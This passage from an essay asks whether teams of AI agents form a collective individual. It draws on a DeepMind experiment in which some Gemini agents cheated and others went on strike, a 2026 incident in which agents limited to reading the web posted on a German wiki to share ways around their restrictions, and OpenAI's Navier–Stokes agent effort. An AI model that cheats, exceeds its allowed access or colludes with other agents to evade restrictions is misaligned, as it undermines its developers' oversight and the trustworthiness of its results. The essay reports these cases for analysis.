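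The objectors used the same channels to resist. One went on strike, another denounced the cheating on the public board, and several proposed repairs. None of this worked, because nobody was monitoring the reports and the agents had no way to remove a false proof or penalise a cheat. By contrast, *P. aeruginosa* cells that respond to the group's signal can poison the cells that don't. DeepMind recommends giving agents ways to settle disputes and impose gradually stronger sanctions. The percentages come from a single run and could be quite different in another.

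Agents may cooperate more readily when another agent's success does not harm them. Clark also describes how, in 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed to only read the internet, not write on it. They used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The wiki became the agents' shared memory, much like the traces termites leave for each other, and they used it to cheat. They shared information and also a purpose that was not their developer's.

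### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Large teams of agents can achieve a great deal. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the researchers divided the agents into groups, and agents could send messages only within their own group. The researchers asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The group that found the proof received ideas from other groups in this way.

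A colony of agents can apparently make a major discovery without talking constantly. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they probably did most of their work privately. If a single group of 10,000 had sent all the messages, each agent would have averaged 270 in 88 hours, or about three an hour.

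People also made many of the decisions that coordinated the effort. The researchers chose the problem and its different versions. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also replaced the agents' model with a better-trained version partway through. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, and that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

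The task also lacked many of the problems in DeepMind's experiment. The agents had no obvious reason to compete for credit, and another model converted the finished proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. A team can succeed even if many members make mistakes, as long as a reliable check catches them. OpenAI does not describe how agents in a group divided the work or decided which results to trust, so its account does not show whether the group had a coherent plan of its own or mainly searched in many directions at once.

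### Measuring AI teams against the three yardsticks

Teams of instances do not meet the evolutionary standard, even in its adapted form. Anyone with access to the weights can run a copy outside the team, and unlike a liver cell, an instance loses no ability to function when it leaves. Teams can also contain serious conflict, as the 100 Gemini agents did. An instance depends completely on its weights and the computers that run it, but this is true whether or not it has ever worked with another instance.

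The informational standard gives a more mixed result. Two instances that answer the same question separately will often give similar answers because they have the same weights, so knowing one answer helps to predict the other. Without a connection, though, they are two similar systems, and changing what one reads has no effect on the other. Messages, shared files or common feedback can connect them, and Riedl's groups show that the state of the whole may then predict its future better than the states of its separate members do. How integrated such a team is depends on the connections and the prompts, so the same weights can produce both loosely and closely coupled groups.

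The agential standard requires a consistent set of beliefs and aims that guides what the group does. The 100 Gemini agents failed it once some were cheating and others were on strike. The Navier–Stokes effort did better. Its groups tried to prove opposite things, but that was a sensible way for the whole project to search, just as a swarm of bees sends scouts to rival nest sites. If we count the researchers, prompts and proof checker as parts of the system, it pursued one goal quite coherently. The case for calling the agents alone a single agent is weaker, because people chose the goal and carried ideas between the groups.

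A shared model did not unify that system either. The work continued after the researchers changed the agents' weights, and it used other AI systems to combine the groups' ideas and check the proof. A common task, a way to pass on results and a reliable test of success did more to unify the agents.
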